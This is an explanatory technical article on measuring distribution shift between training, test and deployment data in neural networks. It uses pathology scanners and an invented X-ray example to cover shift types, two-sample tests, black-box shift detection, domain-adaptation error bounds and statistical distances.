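# Measuring the mismatch between training and test data in neural networks: distribution distances on inputs and outputs as safety evidence

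## What domain mismatch is and where it can be observed

Domain mismatch is a difference between the data developers train or test a neural network on and the data it receives in use. A network learns its task from examples, and its developers estimate its error rate on further examples whose correct answers they know. Both steps assume that later data will come from the same probability distribution as the examples. A new camera, another hospital or a change of season can break that assumption, often without any visible fault in the system.

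To measure the mismatch, one compares a reference set with a target set. The reference set is the data the developers used to train or validate the network. The target set is new data, such as images from another site or everything a system recorded last month. The comparison is appealing mainly because it doesn't require correct answers for the target set, which are slow and expensive to get once a system is in use.

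### One slide on five scanners

Pathology offers an unusually clean example of domain mismatch. Pathologists diagnose breast cancer from thin stained slices of tissue on glass slides, and a scanner turns each slide into an image that a network can process. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) took 384 slides from a Stockholm hospital, one per patient, and scanned each on five machines from three manufacturers. The tissue and stain are identical in all five images of a slide, so any difference between them comes from the scanner.

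Some of the difference is visible in the images. The colours differ clearly between a Grundium scanner and a Philips one, while two machines of the same Hamamatsu model gave images that the eye cannot tell apart. One could compare raw pixels or colour values directly, but a tile of 256 by 256 pixels holds almost 200,000 colour values, and most of them have nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Domain mismatch can also be observed inside the network, in the features produced by an encoder. An encoder is a network, or the first part of one, that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. Thiringer's team ran 14 encoders, nearly all of them large models pretrained on pathology images for general reuse, and got between 512 and 2,560 numbers per tile. If an encoder were unaffected by the scanner, its features would be nearly the same for all five copies of a slide. In one check,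 the team took a slide from one scanner and tested whether its nearest neighbour among another scanner's slides was the same piece of tissue. None of the 14 encoders was reliably robust to the change of scanner, and the features of most were strongly affected by which scanner was used.

Mismatch can also be observed in the network's outputs. The team trained a classifier on top of each encoder to predict class probabilities, such as the probability that a tumour is high-grade. The classifiers' AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one) stayed largely similar across scanners, but their calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) varied.

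Domain mismatch matters when someone uses a predicted probability to make a decision. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to separate dividing cells from lookalikes. They held one scanner out of training and chose the decision cutoff on the other scanners. On one unfamiliar scanner, a network classified 21 percent of the cells as dividing, when 35 percent actually were. Changing the cutoff without changing the ranking of the cells raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of missed cells and false alarms, where 1 is best) from 0.725 to 0.762.

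Training and test data can be compared at three places in a network. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write a network as f = ω ∘ Φ, where Φ extracts the features and ω makes the prediction. Input-side comparisons use the images X or the features Φ(X), and output-side comparisons use the predictions f(X). In the Stockholm slides, every image has a counterpart from each of the other scanners. In practice, a new hospital sends images from different patients, so one can only compare the distribution of one collection with that of the other.

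### Three ways in which domains differ

Researchers do not agree on what a domain is. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) reports that some authors use the term for a distribution over inputs, some for that distribution plus a rule that assigns a label to each input, and some for a sample from the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. The joint distribution is the most convenient starting point because its notation distinguishes the several ways it can change. Domain mismatch then means that P(X, Y) differs between the reference set and the target set.

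Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(X) is the distribution of images, P(Y) is how common each class is, P(Y | X) is how likely each label is for a given image, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of images within each class. The three standard types of shift differ in which of these distributions change and which stay fixed.

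In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". In medicine, the usual causes are differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026).

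In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Medical authors call this prevalence shift, where a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Label shift generally changes P(Y | X) as well. Suppose a dark, ragged outline appears in 80 percent of dividing cells and 10 percent of lookalikes. If 35 percent of the candidate cells at one site are dividing, a cell with that outline is dividing with probability 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.065), or about 81 percent. At a second site, where only 5 percent are dividing, the probability is about 30 percent, even though dividing cells and lookalikes each look the same at both sites.

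Definitions of label shift in the literature can be misleading. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a change in P(Y) that preserves P(Y | X). But if P(Y) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, P(X) must also change, which is covariate shift. The paper's experiments still follow the standard definition of label shift, because they resample test images by label, which leaves the appearance of each class unchanged.

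Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) caused by a change in what the labels mean. *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024) describes this in medicine, where experts disagree about a diagnosis or where an organ ends. A single annotator's style can also drift over the years. Comparing images alone cannot reveal concept shift, since the images may not have changed.

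These types are idealisations. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that each definition leaves some of the four terms unspecified and that the literature often doesn't discuss them. How to classify a new scanner is also less settled than the usual examples suggest. Roschewitz's team counts it as covariate shift, whereas *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) puts it in a separate category, acquisition shift, and adds a variable for the patient's real anatomy, which the scanner records well or badly. The second treatment seems more careful. A new scanner changes how every class looks, so P(X | Y) changes, and it is hard to check whether P(Y | X) stays the same for images that the old scanner could never have produced.

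Guessing the wrong type of mismatch can make estimates worse. Several standard methods use the network's outputs to estimate how common a class is at a new site, assuming that P(X | Y) has not changed. Gao and colleagues tried three of them on the scanner where the network classified 21 percent of cells as dividing. Under that assumption, the lower scores implied a drop in prevalence, so the methods estimated that only 4 to 9 percent of cells were dividing, which was further from the true 35 percent than the network's original figure.

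### Mismatch in training data and mismatch in test data

It matters a great deal for safety which of the developers' data sets fails to match the data in use. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists domain mismatch among fourteen safety concerns for networks that interpret a car's sensor data, and distinguishes two consequences.

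If a network's training data differ from the data it processes in use, it may fail to learn the features it needs, or it may pick up unwanted biases. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained detectors of dividing cells on images from a single scanner. The detectors' mean F1 score was 0.683 on images from the same scanner and 0.359 on images from other scanners.

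If the test data differ from the data in use, the damage is to what people know about the network. The true error of a network f in a domain e is an average over that domain,

R_e(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) | domain e ]

and a test set estimates this average only for the domain from which it comes. A larger test set from the wrong domain gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Either problem can occur without the other. A firm might train a network on images from scanner A, test it on images from scanner B and sell it to hospitals that use scanner B. The network may perform poorly, but the firm will know how poorly from the test. If the firm instead trains on images from both scanners and tests only on images from A, the network may work well in those hospitals, but the firm will have no evidence that it does.

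A model's tested performance may or may not hold on data from other sources. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026), a classifier that recognises how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample reached 89 percent accuracy on slides from its home institution. It reached 81 percent on slides from another scanner by the same manufacturer, and 56 and 50 percent on slides from two hospitals with scanners of other makes. The hospitals differed in more than their scanners, so the scanners may not explain the whole drop. In contrast, the main model in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* outlined tumours about equally well on five scanner models, with a mean overlap with the correct outline of between 82.9 and 84.6 percent. A mismatch in the test data therefore removes the support for an error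 rate, but does not show that the rate is wrong.

Abrecht's team lists change over time as a separate category. Electric scooters arrived on the streets after many teams had recorded their driving data, and a detector trained before then would generally mistake the riders for pedestrians. Measuring this change is the same problem as measuring other kinds of domain mismatch, with last year's recordings as the reference set and this year's as the target set.

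### Why checking single images is not enough

An obvious safeguard is to check each incoming image and raise an alarm if it looks unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) discusses distributional shift largely in these terms. The method works for images taken through a fogged lens or X-rays of the wrong body part.

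Checking images one at a time for outliers fails when every image is ordinary and only the mixture has changed. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, give an example from screening for diabetic eye disease. A manufacturer validates a network on patients from many hospitals and ethnic groups, and then a hospital whose patients come mostly from one of those groups starts to use it. Each retinal photograph resembles many in the reference set, so no image is an outlier, but the validated error rate is an average over a more mixed population than the hospital's. Performance can differ considerably between groups. The share of treatable disease that their own classifier found ranged from 50 to 79 percent, depending on the ethnic group.

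In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) studied the problem using handwritten digits. They tested ODIN, a well-known detector that uses a classifier's confidence to judge whether an image is familiar, and set its threshold so that 95 percent of reference images would pass. When they trained the classifier without any fives and then showed it only fives, the detector flagged 80 percent of them. When they trained it on all ten digits and again showed it only fives, the detector flagged 4 percent. This is no better than chance, since the detector also flags about 5 percent of normal reference images. Counting how often each digit appeared would have revealed the mismatch.

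Comparing collections has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a single bad input. One corrupted image among ten thousand hardly changes the distribution, but a patient's treatment may depend on that image. A system that needs protection from both single bad inputs and shifts across a whole collection should therefore check individual inputs as well as collections.

### How a test decides that two collections differ

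Two samples from the same source always differ a little. A two-sample test is a rule for deciding when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Its null hypothesis is that the reference set and the target set come from the same distribution, and its test statistic is a number that grows as the two sets differ more. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the test detects a shift.

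A permutation test computes a p-value by shuffling the labels "reference" and "target" among the values. Suppose a network gives four reference images tumour probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, and four target images 40, 60, 70 and 80 percent. The means are 35 points apart. If both sets come from the same distribution, every way of splitting the eight values into two groups of four is equally likely. Four of the 70 possible splits put the means at least 35 points apart, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, and the test does not detect a shift at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the 40 and the 50 were swapped, only two splits would be as extreme as the observed one. The p-value would then be 0.029, and the test would detect a shift.

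There are too many ways to divide hundreds of images into two groups to list them all, so a computer tries a random selection. The shuffling must reflect how the data arose. Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole mammography examinations of four images each, because splitting one patient's images between the two groups would produce too many false alarms.

A test's false-positive rate is the share of trials without a shift in which it reports one. The chosen level of 0.05 is meant to cap this rate. The detection rate, or power, is the share of trials with a shift in which the test reports it. Researchers measure it by repeating the test. Roschewitz's team drew a shifted sample 200 times and counted how often the test detected the shift. With 200 repeats, a measured rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Detection depends heavily on the number of images.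 In the retinal study by Koch and colleagues, the best test detected one shift in image quality in 14 percent of trials with 10 test images and in 100 percent with 500. A test that reports no shift is therefore weak evidence on its own that the sets match, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference.

A classifier with C classes produces C probabilities per image, and a common output-side method tests each class separately. Running more tests increases the chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 0.05 level would raise at least one in about 23 percent of trials. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so with C classes the method reports a shift if any p-value is at or below 0.05/C (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*). Roschewitz's team adds a test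 on image features to those on the outputs. For mammograms with four classes of breast density, this gives five p-values, and at least one must be at or below 0.01 for a shift to be reported.

The correction limits false alarms whether or not the tests are independent, but it also causes more shifts to be missed. In the example with eight images, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, so at a level of 0.01 the test could not detect even a large shift without more images.

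## What a change in inputs or in outputs can prove

A two-sample test can compare images or predictions, and the two comparisons support different conclusions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a clinic whose classifier predicts pneumonia in about 0.1 percent of chest X-rays for several months, then in 5 percent in January. Since the classifier is the same, the distribution of X-rays must have changed.

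A change in the distribution of inputs doesn't prove that the distribution of outputs has changed, because an image classifier gives the same prediction for a vast number of different images.

### How much of a change reaches the outputs

As an invented example, suppose every X-ray shows a clear lesion, a faint lesion, a harmless scar or nothing unusual. Patients with either kind of lesion are ill, and everyone else is healthy. The network flags clear lesions and scars as disease and classifies the rest as healthy. The table gives, for a reference set and three possible target sets, the percentage of X-rays of each kind, the percentage the network flags and the network's accuracy.

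| | Clear lesion | Faint lesion | Scar | Nothing unusual | Flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 9 | 1 | 18 | 72 | 27 | 81 |
| Disease more common | 27 | 3 | 14 | 56 | 41 | 83 |
| Scars more common | 9 | 1 | 32 | 58 | 41 | 67 |
| Offsetting changes | 5 | 5 | 22 | 68 | 27 | 73 |

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Every event defined by the outputs is also an event defined by the images. For example, the network flags an X-ray exactly when the X-ray shows a clear lesion or a scar. But some events, such as the presence of a scar, depend on the images in a way that the outputs do not record. The search for the largest difference therefore covers more events for images than for outputs. For a fixed network f, a reference distribution P and a target distribution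 Q, this gives the data-processing inequality:

TV(P_f(X), Q_f(X)) ≤ TV(P_X, Q_X)

When disease becomes more common in the example, the distance is 20 percentage points for the images and 14 for the outputs. When only scars become more common, it is 14 points for both. With the offsetting changes, it is 8 points for the images and zero for the outputs, even though accuracy falls from 81 to 73 percent.

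The same inequality holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Here one can also write down exactly what the outputs lose:

KL(P_X ‖ Q_X) = KL(P_f(X) ‖ Q_f(X)) + average KL among images with the same output

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) uses an identity of this kind to split any shift into a part visible in a monitored score and a part hidden among inputs with the same score. The offsetting changes are entirely in the hidden part. Flagged X-rays with lesions fall from 9 to 5 percent and those with scars rise from 18 to 22 percent, so the flagged total remains 27 percent.

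A hidden shift can be both large and harmless. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) gives an example with two correlated normal variables, x and y, and a score that depends on how y is distributed around the value that x predicts. Let ρ be the correlation between x and y, and σ_x and σ_y their standard deviations. If the mean of x moves by any amount a and the mean of y moves by ρ(σ_y/σ_x)a, the score keeps exactly the same distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of x could move by ten standard deviations and the mean of y by five without changing that distribution. The errors of a predictor that uses the relation between x and y would not change either, so the shift would be harmless to someone who cares only about those errors.

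A shift in the inputs can leave the distribution of a network's outputs unchanged. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) calls such cases trivial to construct but speculates that they are exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary designs them. That seems plausible for shifts whose effects cancel exactly across all of a network's class probabilities, because these probabilities distinguish more images than a yes-or-no prediction does. Partial cancellation is a more realistic worry, because it makes the shift smaller in the outputs and harder to detect with a limited number of images.

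However, the inequality concerns true distributions, and a test only has samples. A few output numbers are much easier to compare than thousands of pixels, so a test on outputs may detect a shift from fewer images than a test on the images themselves. This happened in an experiment by Lipton's team on handwritten digits.

### The theorem behind black-box shift detection

Under label shift, the outputs are more informative than the inequality alone suggests. Lipton and colleagues prove that the true class frequencies change exactly when the frequencies of the predicted classes change. This theorem is the basis of black-box shift detection (BBSD), which runs a two-sample test on a classifier's predictions. It makes three assumptions:

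- Each class looks the same in both sets, so P(X | Y) does not change.
- Every class in the target set also occurs in the reference set.
- The classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for images of each true class, has an inverse.

The proof is short. If the images of a class have the same distribution in both sets, a fixed classifier gives them the same distribution of predictions. Writing ŷ for the predicted class, the share of target images that the classifier assigns to class i is then

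Q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j P(ŷ = i | y = j) Q(y = j)

In matrix form this is r = Cπ, where r lists the shares of the predicted classes, π lists the true class frequencies, and column j of C holds the distribution of predictions for true class j. If the predicted shares are the same in both sets, then C times the difference in true frequencies is zero. An invertible C maps only the zero vector to zero, so the true frequencies must also be the same.

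The equation also gives an estimate of the new frequencies, π = C⁻¹r. Developers can measure C on labelled reference images and get r by counting the predictions on the target set, so they don't need to label any target images.

In the X-ray example, the network has a sensitivity of 0.9, because it flags 9 of every 10 ill patients, and a specificity of 0.8, because it passes 72 of every 90 healthy ones. At prevalence π it flags a share

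r = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.7π

A rise in prevalence from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore raises the flagged share from 0.27 to 0.41. An observer who sees only the 0.41 can recover the prevalence as (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.3.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. The divisor 0.7 is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the divisor is 0.1. With 1,000 target images, the standard error of the flagged share is about 1.6 percentage points for either classifier. Dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of about 2 points for the estimated prevalence, while dividing by 0.1 gives about 16. If a classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often, the divisor is zero and the outputs contain no information about prevalence.

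### One change in the outputs, two possible causes

In the table, the flagged share can also reach 41 percent if prevalence stays at 10 percent but scars become more common. The network then flags more healthy patients, and its specificity drops from 0.8 to about 0.64, which makes the flagged share 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.356, or 0.41. This is a covariate shift because the correct label for each kind of X-ray has not changed, and it is not a label shift because healthy patients' X-rays now look different as a group.

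The formula would again estimate a prevalence of 30 percent, three times the true figure. If disease has become more common, accuracy rises slightly to 83 percent, and about two-thirds of flagged patients are ill. If scars have become more common, accuracy falls to 67 percent, and only 22 percent of flagged patients are ill. No analysis of the yes-or-no predictions can distinguish the two situations, because the predictions have the same distribution in both. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the scanner caused the same kind of error in the prevalence estimates, but in the opposite direction.

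In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues propose using the images to check the label-shift assumption. They weight each reference image by the estimated change in the frequency of its class. If the assumption holds, the weighted reference images should resemble the target images. In the example, the estimated weights are 3 for ill patients and 0.78 for healthy ones, so scars should appear in 14 percent of the target images. Comparing the images would show scars in 32 percent, so the label-shift explanation would fail.

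Passing the check is weaker evidence. The images may match the prediction perfectly even though doctors have meanwhile changed what they count as disease.

### Changes that neither comparison can detect

Concept shift can leave both the images and the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose the X-rays match the reference set, but a new medical guideline stops counting clear lesions as disease. The network still flags 27 percent of patients, but its accuracy falls from 81 to 72 percent. If the guideline instead started counting scars as disease, accuracy would rise to 99 percent. A monitoring system without labels would detect neither change.

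More sensitive statistics can't detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct labels for given inputs change but the distribution of the inputs, X, does not. Image features, predictions and confidence scores are all functions of X, so their distributions stay the same too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this in two domains and found exactly zero change in every label-free measure. Labels do reveal the change, and a team may not need many. With 200 labelled X-rays, it could estimate an accuracy of 72 percent to within about 6 points at 95 percent confidence.

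If the distributions of images and outputs are both unchanged, a team can rule out covariate shift. It can usually rule out label shift too, because a new mix of classes that look different from one another would change the distribution of images. Concept shift remains possible, so this doesn't prove that the network still works.

If the images have changed but the outputs have not, the network may be insensitive to the change, as it might be to a slight tint from a new scanner. Or its errors may cancel out, as in the table's last row, where the network misses more lesions but also flags more scars. Labeling a modest sample would distinguish between these two cases.

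Most substantial shifts can be expected to change both the images and the outputs. A change in both shows that the network is responding to something new in the data, but the response may be correct. For example, a pneumonia classifier should flag more patients during a real outbreak.

The remaining combination, changed outputs with unchanged images, is impossible for a fixed network that receives only the images. If a team's tests appear to show it, sampling error may have caused a false alarm in the output test or made the image test miss a real shift. The team may also have compared compressed copies of the images while the network processed the originals, or a software update may have altered the network. Or the team may have compared features from a separate encoder that discards something the network uses. The data-processing inequality applies to the complete images and to features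 from an earlier layer of the same network, but not to another encoder's features.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Detecting a change is less useful than knowing what it does to the error rate. The best-known theoretical link between the two comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h that chooses between two classes, they prove that

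ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the classifier's error on the reference distribution S, and ε_T(h) is its error on the target distribution T.

The distance d(S, T) depends on H, the class of classifiers to which h belongs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the reference images and some fraction of the target images. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair in H. Computing it requires no labels, and it ignores differences between the reference and target images if no classifier in H could use them.

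The term λ is the smallest sum of errors on the reference and target distributions that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one rule works well on both distributions and large if the labels follow conflicting rules.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target images. Their disagreement on target images exceeds their disagreement on reference images by at most ½ d(S, T). Their disagreement on reference images is at most the sum of their reference errors. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

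In the X-ray example, let H contain every possible rule for the four kinds of image. When scars become more common, the bound is 19 + 14 + 0, or 33 percent, which equals the network's new error. When the guideline stops counting clear lesions as disease, the bound is 19 + 0 + 9, or 28 percent, which also equals the new error. But when disease becomes more common, the bound is 39 percent, while the error is only 17 percent.

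The bound can be this informative only because the example has four kinds of image and known labels. For a deep network, every term after the reference error is hard to use. Calculating λ takes target labels, and anyone with enough of those could measure the target error directly. The distance tends to reach its maximum because deep networks are flexible. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the bound is vacuous if classifiers in H can separate the two domains perfectly, since ½ d(S, T) is then 1 and the bound allows an error of 100 percent. A scanner that gives its images a recognisable tint could produce this result even if the network classified those images well.

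There is also a price for estimating the distance from samples. With m unlabelled images from each domain, a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ has the additional term

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of images to which its classifiers can assign every possible combination of labels. The VC dimension of common deep networks is at least on the order of their number of parameters. If v is one million, 100,000 images from each domain give a term of about 62, although no error rate can exceed 1. Getting the term down to 0.1 would take roughly 80 billion images. Training a domain classifier to tell the two sets apart gives a practical estimate of the distance, but training may not find the best separator. The estimate can then be too low, which is the dangerous direction for a guarantee.

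Later bounds have similar problems. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 of them and found that 22 contained a term that cannot be estimated without target labels. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound. They then computed four bounds on mixtures of two digit collections and of two chest X-ray collections. Breitholtz and Johansson built both tasks so that covariate shift held and every kind of target image also occurred in the reference set, but all four bounds still exceeded 100 percent.

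Some guarantees became informative when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose a starting point for the analysis. Even then, the guarantees applied to the average of many randomly perturbed networks, not to the one network a hospital would install. They also relied on covariate shift, which the researchers had built into the data and which nobody can verify from unlabelled images.

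### What no method can guarantee without target labels

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no method can do without λ. Their central example places points along a line at small, equal intervals. The reference set contains only odd-numbered points, all of class 0, and the target set contains only even-numbered points, all of class 1. The available classifiers predict class 1 below some cutoff and class 0 above it.

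In this example, the cutoff that is perfect for the reference set is wrong on nearly the whole target set, even though the conditions look favourable. Covariate shift holds, since no point has two different labels. The distance between the sets is tiny, because any interval contains nearly the same share of each. For each set, some cutoff classifies every point correctly.

No other learning method can avoid this problem. Suppose the even-numbered points belonged to class 0 instead. A learner would receive the same labelled odd points and unlabelled even points in both cases. Whatever it predicts for the even points, its error rates on them in the two cases add up to 100 percent, so its error rate is at least 50 percent in at least one case.

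The theorems show that neither a small distance between the inputs nor a small λ is enough to guarantee success, even under covariate shift. Together they are enough, as the earlier bound implies, with or without covariate shift.

The example is artificial, since diagnoses don't alternate between almost identical X-rays. But ruling it out requires an assumption about how labels vary, and unlabelled target images cannot confirm that assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly concludes that classifiers that output a set of possible labels can offer a useful guarantee for every class only if there is some restriction on P(Y | X) in the target domain.

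Rosenfeld and Garg make their assumption explicit and get much tighter bounds. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the network on reference images and disagree with it on target images. Their upper bound on the target error is the sum of the reference error, the increase in the critic's disagreement rate from reference to target images, and a term for sampling error. They assume that the network's error increases no more than the critic's disagreement rate does. The critic is a linear function of the network's features or outputs, so it cannot use every visible difference between the domains.

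The bound held in almost every test on a range of image benchmarks, and it stayed informative for accuracy drops as large as 70 percent. These results are useful evidence about similar shifts. However, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so confidence in a new case depends on how closely it resembles the benchmarks. The method would fail under the guideline that stops counting clear lesions as disease. The X-rays haven't changed, so no critic can have a higher disagreement rate on the target set than on the reference set. The bound would stay near 19 percent while the true error was 28 percent.

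Another approach, from *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), gives a learner labelled reference data and unlabelled target data, and requires it either to return a classifier with low target error or to report a shift. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The algorithm that runs in fully polynomial time covers networks with one hidden layer, which are much shallower than the deep networks used in medical imaging. This approach also cannot protect against pure concept shift, because the distribution of the unlabelled inputs does not change.

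### Dividing a drop in accuracy between images and labels

With some labelled target data, a team can measure the drop in performance directly and look for its cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the drop into parts due to a change in X and a part due to a change in Y | X. The difficulty is that one can only compare the two labelling relations on inputs that occur in both domains. They therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the reference distribution P and the target distribution Q. If R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average losses on input x in the two domains, the increase in loss is

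E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is large if the target set contains more of the inputs that were already difficult in the reference set. The middle term holds the inputs fixed and changes only the labelling relation, so it is the Y | X part. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the reference set.

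To estimate the terms, the team trains a domain classifier on equal numbers of reference and target examples. The team then weights each reference example by its estimated probability of coming from the target set, and each target example by its estimated probability of coming from the reference set. Examples that the classifier cannot classify with confidence get the most weight.

In one test, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted whether people had a job with 70 percent accuracy there and 61 percent in Maryland. The method attributed 0.78 points of the drop to difficult but familiar inputs, 6.29 to a change in Y | X and 1.35 to unfamiliar inputs, with standard errors of about one point or less. Cai's team had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Adding it raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent. A missing variable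 can therefore change Y | X even when the labels keep the same meaning.

In a test on satellite images, the training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. A standard network was about 7.4 points less accurate on the target images, and the method attributed essentially all of the loss to changes in the distribution of the network's features. A second network was given domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network towards features that look alike in both domains. It lost about 7.0 points, but the method attributed 5.3 of those points to a changed relation between features and labels. The adversarial training had made the feature distributions more similar but had barely reduced the loss of accuracy. A small distance between feature distributions is therefore poor evidence of safety if the developers trained the network to make that distance small.

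The method works for average losses such as the error rate, but not directly for an F1 score. It also requires the two domains to overlap, and images from different scanners may barely overlap. If a domain classifier can identify the scanner behind every image, the shared distribution is empty, and the data cannot separate the scanner's effect on the images from a change in the labels.

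## Statistical distances and what happens to them in high dimension

The X-ray example had only four kinds of image with known probabilities, so we could calculate the total variation distance with a few subtractions. In practice, a team has two finite collections in which almost no image occurs twice, and it has to estimate the distance between the distributions they came from. Some distances are easy to estimate from a few hundred images, but others would need more images than anyone could record.

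As before, P is the reference distribution and Q is the target distribution. Their densities are p and q. Each sample has n images, and each image consists of d numbers. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072.

### Distances based on the ratio of probabilities

With densities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section becomes an average over reference data:

KL(P ‖ Q) = ∫ p(x) log[p(x) / q(x)] dx

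The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Swapping P and Q usually changes its value, which is infinite if P gives some probability to a region where Q gives none. Estimating it requires the density ratio p/q at typical reference images.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their even mixture M = ½P + ½Q:

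JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Suppose someone draws an image from P or Q with equal chance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information the image carries about which one it came from. It can't exceed one bit, or log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Estimating it requires the same density ratio, but evaluated at images from both sets.

Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is also half the area between the two densities:

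TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

With equal numbers of reference and target images, no domain classifier can identify an image's source with accuracy above ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance. Estimating TV requires knowing which density is higher at each point, and by how much. In *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023) say they know of no consistent estimator, one that converges to the true value as the sample grows. Estimators do exist for sufficiently smooth densities, but they run into the high-dimensional problems described below.

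The Hellinger distance H measures how much the densities overlap:

H²(P, Q) = 1 − ∫ √[p(x) q(x)] dx

The Hellinger distance H runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and estimating it requires both densities. It bounds the total variation distance TV from both sides, with H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 H.

All four measures depend only on the two densities at each point, not on how far apart the points are. If someone scrambled every image in both sets with the same reversible rule, none of the four values would change. Kansal and colleagues see this as convenient in theory but prefer distances that account for geometry when judging simulated data.

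### Distances based on order or geometry

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic applies to a single number per image, such as its brightness or its predicted tumour probability. Let F_P(t) be the share of reference values at or below t, and F_Q(t) the share of target values. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

KS(P, Q) = max over t of |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|

Estimating the two shares requires only sorting the values. But images have no natural order, so the statistic doesn't extend easily to inputs made up of many numbers.

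The Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as piles of earth and asks how far one must move the earth, on average, to turn one pile into the other:

W₁(P, Q) = min over γ of E_γ ‖X − Y‖

Here γ is a transport plan, a way of pairing points X from P with points Y from Q that matches all of the probability in both distributions. The variant W₂ averages squared distances and takes the square root of that average. With two samples of n images each, one has to find the pairing of reference and target images with the smallest average distance. For single numbers, this only requires sorting both lists and pairing them in order.

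The energy distance needs no pairing. Its square is

D²(P, Q) = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

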